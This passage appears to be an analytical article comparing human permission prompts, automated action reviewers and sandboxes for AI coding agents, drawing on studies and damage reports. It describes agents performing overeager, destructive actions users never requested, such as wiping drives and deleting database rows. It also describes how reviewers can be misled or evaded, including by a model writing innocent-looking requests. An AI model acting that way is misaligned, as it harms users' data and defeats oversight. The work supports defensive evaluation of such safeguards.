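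Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the planted command appeared. People who approve everything quickly may get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 could have been more careless from the start.

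Fatigue within a session can't explain most of the misses, because testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even at the beginning. If a sandbox removed 84% of prompts, as it did for Anthropic's staff, a session with 50 prompts would have 8. The user would be more attentive over those 8 prompts than later in a longer session, but would still approve most dangerous commands if these rates hold.

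### How far the 13.6% applies to developers

The testers had little to lose because they worked in an environment that the study had set up. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. Nearly half of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they read requests carefully, far above 13.6%, though those were different people describing their own habits.

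Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result is an average over people. It doesn't show whether a few careful people catch nearly all such commands or everyone catches one occasionally. An employer would want to know, because it could give the riskiest work to the careful few if they exist.

Anthropic sells auto mode, the alternative to manual approval, and published the experiment in the post announcing auto mode as the default. The post doesn't list the commands or explain how they were chosen. If they resembled the commands Anthropic had designed its classifier to block, 89% would overstate how well auto mode handles other dangers. The margin of error on the human rate is only about two percentage points, so sampling error is not a serious concern.

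A reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command, so assessing the judgement of the testers and auto mode also requires knowing how often they stopped harmless ones. Anthropic gives neither figure for this experiment. In everyday use, Claude Code users refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers refused ordinary prompts about as often, they noticed something wrong with the dangerous ones, but not very reliably.

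Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is weak because users chose their own modes, a model graded the harm, and the safety system may flag different kinds of sessions in each mode. But the results suggest that people also approve seriously harmful actions in real work.

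### Eighteen decisions in a simulated day

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes an experiment by Ting Yan in which people did much better. Yan analysed the decisions of 113 adults in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, which included sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing the travel plans. The user's requests required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overeager, meaning they went beyond what the user had authorised. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 lounge pass, read the user's bank transactions and post publicly that the user was travelling. Every prompt described the action in plain language.

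Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- With per-action approval, they allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- With automated review, a model allowed 8 of the actions and sent the other 10 to the participant.
- With standing rules, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

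| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overeager actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

The assistant completed 94.1% of the required actions with per-action approval and 96.9% with automated review, and completion was also high with standing rules. After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the first difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited extra people for the standing-rules group only, but the differences were somewhat larger among the people originally assigned at random.

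Standing rules removed about 40% of the prompts but did not reliably save time. The adjusted saving was 12.9 seconds, with a 95% interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. This figure includes the time users spent writing the rules, which they do only once, so the saving would probably grow with longer use.

The rules gave weak protection mainly because 114 of the 140 were "ask" rules. Under these rules, participants were asked about 199 of the group's 245 overeager actions and approved 133. Only 15 overeager actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every private-data action in the experiment was overeager, so a "never" rule for private data would have blocked them all without stopping any required work, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it.

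People with standing rules also approved a larger share of the overeager actions they saw. Some of this is a selection effect, because those who chose "never" had no prompt to refuse. But counting everyone with standing rules, 19 of 35 let the assistant read private messages, compared with 12 of 34 people with per-action approval. Yan's data don't show why. Nearly half of the people with standing rules approved at least one action of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

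The blocking rates also depend on what counts as overeager. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Of the 34 people with per-action approval, 30 allowed the call, possibly because many of them found it useful. Excluding the call, per-action approval blocked about 68% of the overeager actions and automated review blocked about 60%.

### Why the two experiments disagree

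Per-action approval did slightly better than automated review in Yan's experiment and far worse in Anthropic's. Much of this conflict comes from differences in what the automated reviewers could do. Yan's reviewer could allow an action or send it to the participant, but not block one. It sent on all seven overeager actions, so people made the final decision on each in both groups. The experiment therefore compared people who answered 18 prompts with people who answered 10. If the reviewer had blocked everything it sent on, it would have stopped all seven overeager actions, but also three required ones, including the ride to the airport.

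In both experiments, a model picked out the bad actions more reliably than people did. It is still unclear why people stopped about 60% of the bad actions in one experiment and 14% in the other.

| | Anthropic | Yan |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Paid testers in a coding study | People outside the software industry |
| Prompts | More than 50 in some sessions | 18 with per-action approval |
| Bad actions | One per person | 7 of 18 |
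| What the prompt showed | A command | A description in plain language |
| What made the action bad | Clear danger | The user had not asked for it |
| Share that people stopped | 13.6% | 59.6% with per-action approval |

The number of prompts explains little of the gap. Anthropic's testers caught only 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, and in Yan's experiment, people who got 10 prompts blocked no more than people who got 18.

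The clarity of the prompt probably matters more. Anyone can understand "Read your recent bank transactions", but even a programmer can find a shell command hard to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 31 of its 290 damage reports to prompts that showed a command rather than its effect on the user's files.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of clearer prompts. The study had 80 volunteers, with 20 using each of four prompt designs. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an office agent, half of them malicious. Some of the malicious requests looked harmless on their own. In one, the agent asks to send a report to an approved auditor, but has filled it with raw invoice data that the user wanted to keep private.

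| What the prompt showed | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

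Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from reorganising it could be chance, because the 95% interval runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. With the clearest prompt, people stopped three quarters of malicious requests, but they also refused 14% of harmless ones, and their median decision time was twice as long as with the short description. At that rate, 10,000 decisions would take about 92 hours instead of 45. Prompts this detailed therefore make more sense in a tool that rarely asks than in one that asks about every command.

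Legibility can't be the whole explanation, though. Even with the short description, volunteers stopped 45% of the malicious requests, more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers.

Bad actions were also much more common in the smaller experiments than in Anthropic's. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were malicious, and seven of Yan's 18 actions were overeager, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among ordinary ones. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the prevalence effect, in which people miss more events when those events are rare. Hossain and colleagues likewise expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare. Seriously harmful commands are probably rarer in ordinary work than the one per session that Anthropic planted, so real catch rates could be even lower.

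The prevalence effect also makes a second human approver less useful. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and their mistakes were independent, they would catch about 25% between them. But *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* points out that people who see the same low rate of bad cases can make correlated errors, so the two would catch fewer than that.

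A difference in expertise could have worked in either direction, depending on how many of Anthropic's testers could tell what the planted command would do. Anthropic calls its testers professional, which suggests an advantage, but Yan's decisions needed no technical knowledge, while Anthropic doesn't report how well its testers understood shell commands.

Participants also had different tasks. Yan told people to make decisions about the assistant's actions, "like supervising a new assistant", and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers were there to review requests. Anthropic's testers were in a coding study, and the prompts were only part of the session. Developers are usually in the same position as Anthropic's testers, because they want to finish their work and the prompt interrupts it.

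The low rate is probably due mainly to the rarity of bad actions and the competing task, and made worse by hard-to-read commands. Anthropic's experiment is closer to everyday coding in both respects, despite the company's commercial interest. Yan's is a better guide to what people can do when judging actions is their whole job. This explanation is still a judgement, because the experiments differ in several ways at once. An experiment that planted several dangerous commands in a random half of the sessions and one in each of the rest would show how much rarity matters.

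*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* is more favourable to human approval. It argues that people are indispensable because a user's request often leaves out information that a reviewing model would need, and because attackers can manipulate the reviewing model too. The airport call illustrates the missing information, since nearly everyone allowed it although the user hadn't asked for it, and a model could not have known that from the request. A command that deletes a production database by mistake is different, because almost no user wants it. Prompts therefore seem most useful for asking what the user wants, and much less useful for catching a rare dangerous command among dozens of routine ones.

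### Checking plans and finished work

Users can also step in before the agent starts or after it finishes. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four oversight strategies. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but they did not improve people's ability to correct such actions as much once the actions were visible. People's interventions depended partly on whether they recognised that a moment called for judgement. Reviewing a plan may therefore help mainly by preventing problematic actions, which leaves users fewer to catch in time.

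Two other studies of computer-use agents also found drawbacks to closer supervision. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people completed eight tasks alone and eight more while supervising OpenAI's browser agent, Operator. According to Hossain and colleagues, supervising the agent helped people avoid manipulative web designs but narrowed their attention and took more mental effort. They also note that the interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) helped people find agents' errors faster but raised their false confidence.

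People miss many errors in finished code as well. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. On some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, so effective final review also takes time.

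Programming skill helped with this kind of review. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with coding agents made no measurable difference. If the same is true of permission prompts, using an agent for a long time won't by itself make someone better at catching its mistakes.

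A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure. When a correct task came between the failure and the silent defect, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people were in this second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, approval rates for agents' pull requests rose over time, possibly because reviewers got used to agents. Those pull requests did not get smaller, and approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same period. A reviewer's experience predicted the rise better than the calendar date did, which makes a general improvement in the agents a less likely explanation. The study is observational, but it suggests that the decline in attention isn't limited to a single long session.

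Feedback may counteract some of this. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed after the first three tasks, and participants then fixed 51.4% of silent defects in the second round, up from 27.8% in the first. Practice may account for part of the gain. Developers who approve a bad command rarely get such feedback unless the damage is obvious.

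## Tests of automated reviewers

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment it stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for people. Automated reviewers can also block harmless work, but Anthropic's account of the experiment doesn't cover this. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published broader tests of their reviewers in spring 2026. The two companies' reviewers examine different sets of actions, so similar percentages can mean different things.

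### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work in a Git repository. Auto mode would handle the agent's actions roughly like this:

1. The agent searches the project and edits a file in it. Claude Code lets both through unreviewed, because a search changes nothing and the user can undo the edit with version control.
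2. The agent writes a command that deletes a batch of branches from the shared server. This goes to the classifier, which starts with a fast filter. The filter answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and has instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter flags the command, the classifier considers the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. Most harmless actions that the filter flagged go ahead at this point. This one stays blocked, because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.
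4. Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent, with an instruction to look for a safer route and not for a way around the block. The agent might delete only the local branches, or ask.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

In March, an unattended run ended at the fifth step because nobody was there to answer the permission prompt. Anthropic has since changed this, and the agent now continues without the blocked action.

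The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. These are left out because an explanation could persuade the classifier to allow a bad command, and the output could include a web page with instructions aimed at the classifier. As a result, if the agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't check whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up. When Anthropic added the explanations and outputs, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions. It missed the fewest when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

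### What Codex's reviewer sees

In Codex, auto-review examines only actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. These are mainly requests to act outside the sandbox, which were 720 of the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's snapshot. Auto-review does not check a command that deletes half the files in the workspace, because the sandbox already allows writing there. In auto mode without a sandbox, the classifier would normally check the same shell command.

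Codex's reviewer gets more material for each decision. According to OpenAI, it typically receives the agent's visible messages and relevant command output, and it can make read-only checks, though it rarely does. It therefore has a better chance of tracing where a job number came from, but its input also includes text that the agent or an attacker may have written.

When the automated reviewer denies an action, the Codex agent has to find a safer route or ask the user. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer checks each retry and still denies some.

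### False positives and false negatives

An automated reviewer's false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it allows. False positives hinder the user's work, and false negatives reduce protection.

In March 2026, Anthropic published false positive and false negative rates for an automated reviewer. The company measured false positives on tool calls from its employees' work. It measured false negatives on overeager actions from real sessions and on synthetic attempts to send private data out.

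| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning step | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step can only release actions that the filter has flagged, so it can't catch any that the filter missed. It cut wrongly blocked calls from about 850 to 40 per 10,000, but the classifier then missed more than twice as many overeager actions. Anthropic chose this balance because the filter alone would have made auto mode hard to use.

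### What 0.4% means over a long session

If mistakes fall at random, a rate of 0.4% means one wrong block in every 250 harmless actions that the classifier reviews.

| Harmless actions reviewed | Expected wrong blocks, both steps | Chance of at least one | Expected wrong blocks, filter alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2 | 18% | 4 |
| 250 | 1 | 63% | 21 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 98% | 85 |

With the filter alone, a session would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 235 reviewed actions, so users couldn't leave an agent running overnight. With both steps, it would reach the limit after about 5,000. The seven-hour run of about 1,050 actions described earlier would have at most four wrong blocks, and probably fewer, because the classifier doesn't review searches and edits in the project. Anthropic says that an agent usually needs only one retry after a wrong block.

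Real mistakes probably cluster, though. If a task requires writing to storage that the classifier doesn't recognise as the team's own, the agent may be blocked every time it tries, and after three blocks in a row the user has to step in. Anthropic attributes these repeated blocks to a lack of context, and advises new organisations to list their code host and main internal services first. It doesn't say whether its employees had done so before the test. If they had, a customer starting with the default settings should expect an error rate above 0.4%.

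Dangerous actions are so rare that even a classifier with a low false positive rate can be wrong about most of the actions it blocks. Suppose that one reviewed action in 10,000 is dangerous, as in the earlier estimate for permission prompts. For every 10,000 actions, the classifier would wrongly block 40 and have an 83% chance of stopping the dangerous one, so about 98% of its blocks would be wrong. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, it would stop about eight of the ten dangerous actions and still wrongly block 40. That many wrong blocks may be acceptable when the agent only has to retry after each one and a missed action could destroy a database. But a user who looks through the blocked actions will mostly find harmless ones, and could get used to approving them.

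### How little 52 cases can establish

The false positive rate is fairly precise, since chance would move it by only about a tenth of a percentage point in a sample of 10,000. The 17% miss rate is much less certain. It corresponds to nine misses in 52 cases, and its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% would be 3.4 cases, which isn't a whole number. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, but doesn't explain the figure.

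The set of 52 cases is small, and it also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, because every case came from a session in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The missing actions could well be harder for a model to detect too. Anthropic also used this set to tune the filter and to choose what the classifier reads, which tends to make the results look better than they would on new cases. The synthetic test has a larger sample, but its cases are invented and cover only one kind of harm.

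In most of the misses it examined, Anthropic found that the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request), the classifier treated this as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried to correct this with different instructions, but the drawbacks of each version outweighed its benefits.

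*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* gives this missing information as a reason to keep people involved. A classifier that can't tell what the user meant could still refuse until the user says more, and Anthropic's rules call for that. But refusing more often would bring back some of the false positives, so the missing information limits how low both rates can go together.

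Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks in *Measuring the Permission Gate* and found much higher error rates than Anthropic did. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones it reviewed. The researchers attribute the gap to the different workload, so both sets of rates may be correct, but a team whose requests are usually vague can't count on Anthropic's lower rates.

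The March figures are also for an older version. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then and runs on Sonnet 5 by default now. Anthropic has since given it more context, including the project's CLAUDE.md file and a check for unsaved work before a command that would discard it. The August announcement included no new false positive rate, so it doesn't show whether the current version blocks harmless work more or less often than the old one.

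### Why 99.1% approval doesn't prove good judgement

Trębacz and colleagues reported in April 2026 that Auto-review approved 99.1% of real escalations and denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager ones. The reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning effort.

The 99.1% approval rate shows that the reviewer rarely denies requests, but a reviewer that approved everything, including harmful requests, would score 100%. If seven of the 720 escalations in OpenAI's snapshot were harmful, a reviewer that denied only those seven would make no mistakes. One that approved those seven and denied seven harmless requests would make fourteen mistakes, yet both would approve 713 of 720, or 99%.

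The test also used people's decisions as its standard. It took escalations that users had approved in March and measured how many the reviewer also approved. If those users were approving prompts without reading them, some of the requests were bad, and the test counted the reviewer's approval of those as correct. Some of the 0.9% that the reviewer denied may have been requests the users should have refused. The 0.9% is best read as the reviewer's rate of disagreement with OpenAI's staff, and it estimates the false positive rate only if nearly everything they approved was harmless.

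The 90.3% is better evidence of judgement, because a reviewer can only score well by recognising the bad requests. Auto-review still missed 9.7% of them, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases. That rate can't be compared directly with auto mode's 17% for overeager actions, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real. Anthropic's classifier missed only 5.7% of its synthetic cases, though these involved a different kind of harm.

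The false positive rates aren't comparable either. OpenAI's 0.9% applies only to escalations, so it amounts to about six or seven denials per 10,000 actions of all kinds. Anthropic's 0.4% would mean 40 denials if all 10,000 actions went to the classifier. The Codex sandbox lets most harmless actions through before review, which probably prevents more false positives than any difference between the two models.

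### Tokens, delay and denials

At launch, Anthropic warned that auto mode might slightly affect token use, cost and speed, but gave no figures. Each check sends part of the conversation and the proposed action to the classifier, and the command waits for the answer. The reasoning step's input is nearly identical to the filter's, so the provider can reuse the earlier computation, reducing the overhead. If half of the 1,050 actions in a seven-hour run needed a check, and assuming one second per check, the delay would be about nine minutes.

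In August, Anthropic stopped charging for the classifier's tokens on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Separate classifier calls still count towards usage on Enterprise plans and for customers who pay through the API or a cloud provider. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review actions as part of the agent's ordinary model requests, so there are no separate calls to count.

Codex's reviewer may be more expensive to run in some projects. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a user found that the reviewer accounted for far more of a month's 12,092 turns than the models the team had chosen. This suggests that a team whose work keeps crossing the sandbox boundary can end up with more turns spent on review than on coding. However, a single complaint can't show what is typical, and because a turn can be short, the count doesn't show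 that the reviewer used most of the tokens.

Users can also accept more delay in return for more protection. By default, a narrow allow rule, such as one for `npm test`, still lets a command skip the classifier. Anthropic offers a setting that suspends all such rules for shell commands, so commands that used to run at once have to wait for the classifier. If the classifier fails to return a decision, Claude Code blocks the action, which means an outage can also stop harmless work.

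Gusto is the only customer to provide a figure on denials. It found at least one in about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but a count of denials can't show that. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and reviewed an average of about 26 of them per session, about a tenth of sessions would contain a denial even if the agents never tried anything dangerous. One Gusto engineer did say that the denials he had seen made sense. Gusto could settle the matter by checking how many of a few hundred denied actions its engineers would have wanted to stop.

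Interruptions fell steeply under both reviewers. The 10% figure does not measure interruptions, since an agent can often continue after a denial without asking anyone.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Test sets measure single decisions. Anthropic also tried to measure harm in real use, through its comparison of sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. It used only accounts whose owners had let it use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored 7 or more and the user hadn't explicitly requested it, which gives the earlier figures of 6.3% under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

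These are shares of flagged sessions, so they are weak evidence about all sessions unless the safety system flags both modes in the same way. Suppose that serious unrequested harm occurs in ten of 100,000 sessions in each mode, and that the system flags all ten. If it flags 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions in total, harm appears in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions, even though auto mode prevented no harm. The system might flag more harmless auto mode sessions because they run longer, or because a blocked attempt looks alarming in the record. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of sessions in either group or the share of each mode that the system flags.

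Users chose their own mode, which could bias the result in either direction. They may have turned on auto mode for routine work and kept manual approval for production systems, where a mistake is more likely to reach severity 7. That would make auto mode look safer than it is. But auto mode sessions also tend to contain more actions, so more can go wrong in each one, which would have the opposite effect.

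Manual approval also complicates the second scale. A user who knowingly approves a prompt to delete rows has consented, even if the original request never mentioned deletion. If the grading model considered only the original request, some of the 6.3% was harm that the user had accepted. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being at least as safe as manual approval, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment with planted commands. Counts of serious harm per 100,000 actions in each mode, from a random sample of all sessions, would be much more useful.

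### Why a reviewer doesn't replace a sandbox

Both companies warn against relying on the reviewer alone. Anthropic says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". In adversarial tests, each reviewer approved some actions it should have stopped, and both companies have worked on fixes.

A sandbox applies the same rules every time, so rewording a command won't open an address that isn't on the allowlist. But it can't distinguish commands by their purpose. An allowlist that includes GitHub permits a push to the team's private repository and also a push that makes the same code public. Auto mode's classifier can stop the public push, because Anthropic now has it check whether the destination is public, private or trusted. The sandbox can stop an upload to a stranger's server that the classifier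 has misclassified as routine diagnostics.

A sandbox also gives the reviewer fewer chances to make mistakes, because fewer actions need review. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, reviewing 720 actions instead of 10,000 would reduce wrong blocks from 40 to about three. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, since actions that cross the sandbox boundary are harder to judge than the average action.

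A sandbox offers less protection against a reviewer's mistakes when the reviewer's job is to grant exceptions to it. If Auto-review wrongly approves a request to run a command outside the sandbox, the sandbox can't limit the damage. The risk is smaller when Claude Code approves network access for a single command, because the command still runs inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model that deliberately hid its aims could write an innocent-looking request, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where no review takes place.

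For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. Some of its customers already limit their use of auto mode. Engineers at Nuro use it but block the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletion, in their settings. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and verifies each call by hand. He then has few decisions to make and knows that each one matters. These conditions are much closer to those in which people caught most of the bad actions than to those in which they caught one in seven.

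## Case reports of damage, breakage and redesign

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* draws on 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents destroying users' files. Most of them (205) are issues on GitHub, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. The reports cover 13 agent programs, most often Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

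Of the reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a flaw not shown to have caused damage. The collection also includes complaints about too many permission prompts, such as one from a Codex user on Windows who had to approve every shell command.

Agents overwrote files in 44% of the 207 reports of harm or attacks and deleted them in 39%. The other 17% were leaks of secrets. The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42% of cases. A sandbox that confines the agent to that folder would do little about the other 58%. Where the outcome is known, the user could easily undo the damage in 31% of cases and permanently lost some or all of the data in 40%.

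User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information; six reports fit both descriptions. One Codex prompt showed only the first command in a chain. In another report, a user who wasn't reading the prompts kept approving commands that deleted configuration files.

In one report, a permission prompt let a user stop Copilot from deleting a whole folder when the user had asked it to move one file. People have little reason to file a bug report when a prompt works, so the collection probably understates how often prompts help.

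The researchers blamed the agent programs more often (218 reports) than the models (168) or the user's review. In 77 reports, a program restricted its built-in file tools but not the shell, so an agent that couldn't read a file with the built-in tool could print it with a shell command. So some of the people who lost files had left the protections on.

### A wiped drive

A user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, asked the agent to clear a project's cache, which holds temporary files that a program can recreate. The agent ran `rmdir /s /q`, a Windows command that deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. An error in handling quotation marks made the command target the whole D: drive instead of the intended folder. Antigravity had marked the command as safe to run automatically, so the user got no prompt before it wiped the drive.

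A prompt might not have prevented the deletion of files on the drive. It would probably have shown a long command that mentioned the cache folder, and a user who had just asked the agent to delete the cache would have had good reason to approve it. A sandbox that allowed writes only in the project would have stopped the deletion regardless of any error in the quotation marks.

A Cursor user's agent ran the same command, again with broken quotation marks, and erased more than 350 GB from a D: drive. This user had been more careful and had switched on Cursor's protections against deleting files and against touching files outside the project, but they didn't stop a deletion that went through the shell.

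Two of the collection's 290 entries, a Reddit post and a security analysis, appear to describe the same wiped drive in the Antigravity case, although the researchers meant to remove duplicates. A few such pairs wouldn't change the main findings, but they could make small differences between categories unreliable.

### Why the reports give no rate of harm

A collection of complaints can't give a rate of harm without a total to divide by, such as the number of sessions in which agents worked on people's files. The 97 reports about Claude Code and 37 about Cursor don't show that Claude Code is more dangerous, because it may have more users, or users who are more inclined to file issues on GitHub, where most of the reports came from.

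The collection is also skewed towards harm that people notice. People are more likely to write about losing a drive than about losing ten minutes of edits, which they simply restore. A stolen password may never be noticed. In 8% of the cases where the user's awareness is known, the victim remained unaware, and those reports came from security researchers.

Automatic approval was involved in 80 of the reports, or 28%, and a quarter of Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. The similarity of these shares doesn't show that automatic approval adds no risk, because the reports cover 13 products over two years and many describe program flaws unrelated to approval settings. A fair comparison would need the share of all sessions in each mode that ended in damage, which Anthropic's study of flagged sessions doesn't provide.

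The reports are much better evidence of how damage happens than of how often it happens. The two wiped drives show that a misread path can make a sensible command destructive, and that a setting called file protection may not cover shell commands.

### When the sandbox breaks the work

In 41 of the 290 reports, a sandbox either blocked test suites, project builds or the graphics processor that machine-learning programs need, or failed to protect files that it should have. At least eight of the listed reports concern Codex's sandbox on Windows. One user couldn't run any commands, and another found that the sandbox's set-up failed in six successive versions. OpenAI may have fixed these faults since March 2026, but by then several users had given the agent full access.

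Name lookup, which turns a name such as github.com into a numerical address, is a recurring problem. In *Agent-shell sandbox DNS resolution broken*, a spring 2026 thread on Cursor's forum, hashr47 (2026) reported that the agent's shell commands on an Ubuntu server couldn't find any website, even with full network permission. The user traced this to the sandbox hiding the folder that held the lookup settings. Cursor's built-in tool for fetching web pages still worked, but command-line tools for GitHub, Amazon's cloud and Docker did not.

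A Cursor employee reproduced the fault and later suggested switching to a mode without the sandbox until a fix arrived. One user replied that this wasn't acceptable in their environment. They had instead spent hours engineering their own proxy, which they had to configure for every address the agent needed to reach.

In *Linux sandbox*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Antigravity users reported that every command the agent tried failed after an update in 2026, including `echo foo`, which only prints a word. One of them checked the relevant permissions, then successfully ran the equivalent operation by hand outside Antigravity. The agent kept retrying and finally asked the user to run the commands. Another user got it working by changing the security mode from "Sandboxed" to "Full access", but warned others that this removed the sandbox rather than repairing it. In *Since antigravity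 IDE 2.0, Agent can't use terminal "connection reset by peer"*, a user with the same error had already tried full access without success.

One Windows user found that Antigravity was wrapping its commands in `sandbox-exec`, a sandbox program that exists only on macOS. According to *Windows: Terminal commands fail due to macOS sandbox-exec*, the agent repeated the failing command, wasting time and tokens. Cursor's agent behaved similarly before Cursor improved its error messages.

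A sandboxed agent may be unable to connect to Docker, and the thread *Cursor 2.5* points to a separate report of this on macOS. When the agent itself runs inside a container, its sandbox has to set up a second restricted view of the same files, and the two layers can conflict. One Codex user found that the sandbox had made the project folder read-only inside a development container, so the agent couldn't edit the code.

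Other failures come from settings that work as the vendor intended but not as users expect. In Cursor, an administrator's allowlist replaces the default list instead of adding to it, so a company that enters one internal server could cut its agents off from the usual package servers. In *Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working*, a user had allowed GitHub's address but still had to approve a command that used it. According to the reply, the allowlist controls what a running command can reach, while Cursor decides whether to ask for approval in a separate, earlier step.

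These complaints are good evidence that a fault exists, especially when the vendor reproduces it, but they are less reliable about the cause. hashr47 announced that a new version had solved the problem, then realised that the successful test had been on a Mac and not on the Linux server. Later the same user thought the fault affected only one of Cursor's modes, then met it in the other. In *Git Push/SSH Not Working in Cursor Terminal After macOS Update*, a user blamed Cursor's sandbox because the same Git commands worked in the ordinary Mac terminal. That suspicion is reasonable, but the thread's title points to the operating system update as another possible cause, and the two terminals could behave differently for other reasons.

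The number of complaints also doesn't show how many people a fault affects. The Cursor employee expected the lookup fault to hit most Ubuntu and Debian machines and was surprised that so few people had reported it. The fault may have affected fewer machines than expected, or many users may have run into it and switched the sandbox off without writing to the forum. In the second case, the number of complaints would understate both the breakage and the loss of protection.

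### How Anthropic rebuilt Cowork

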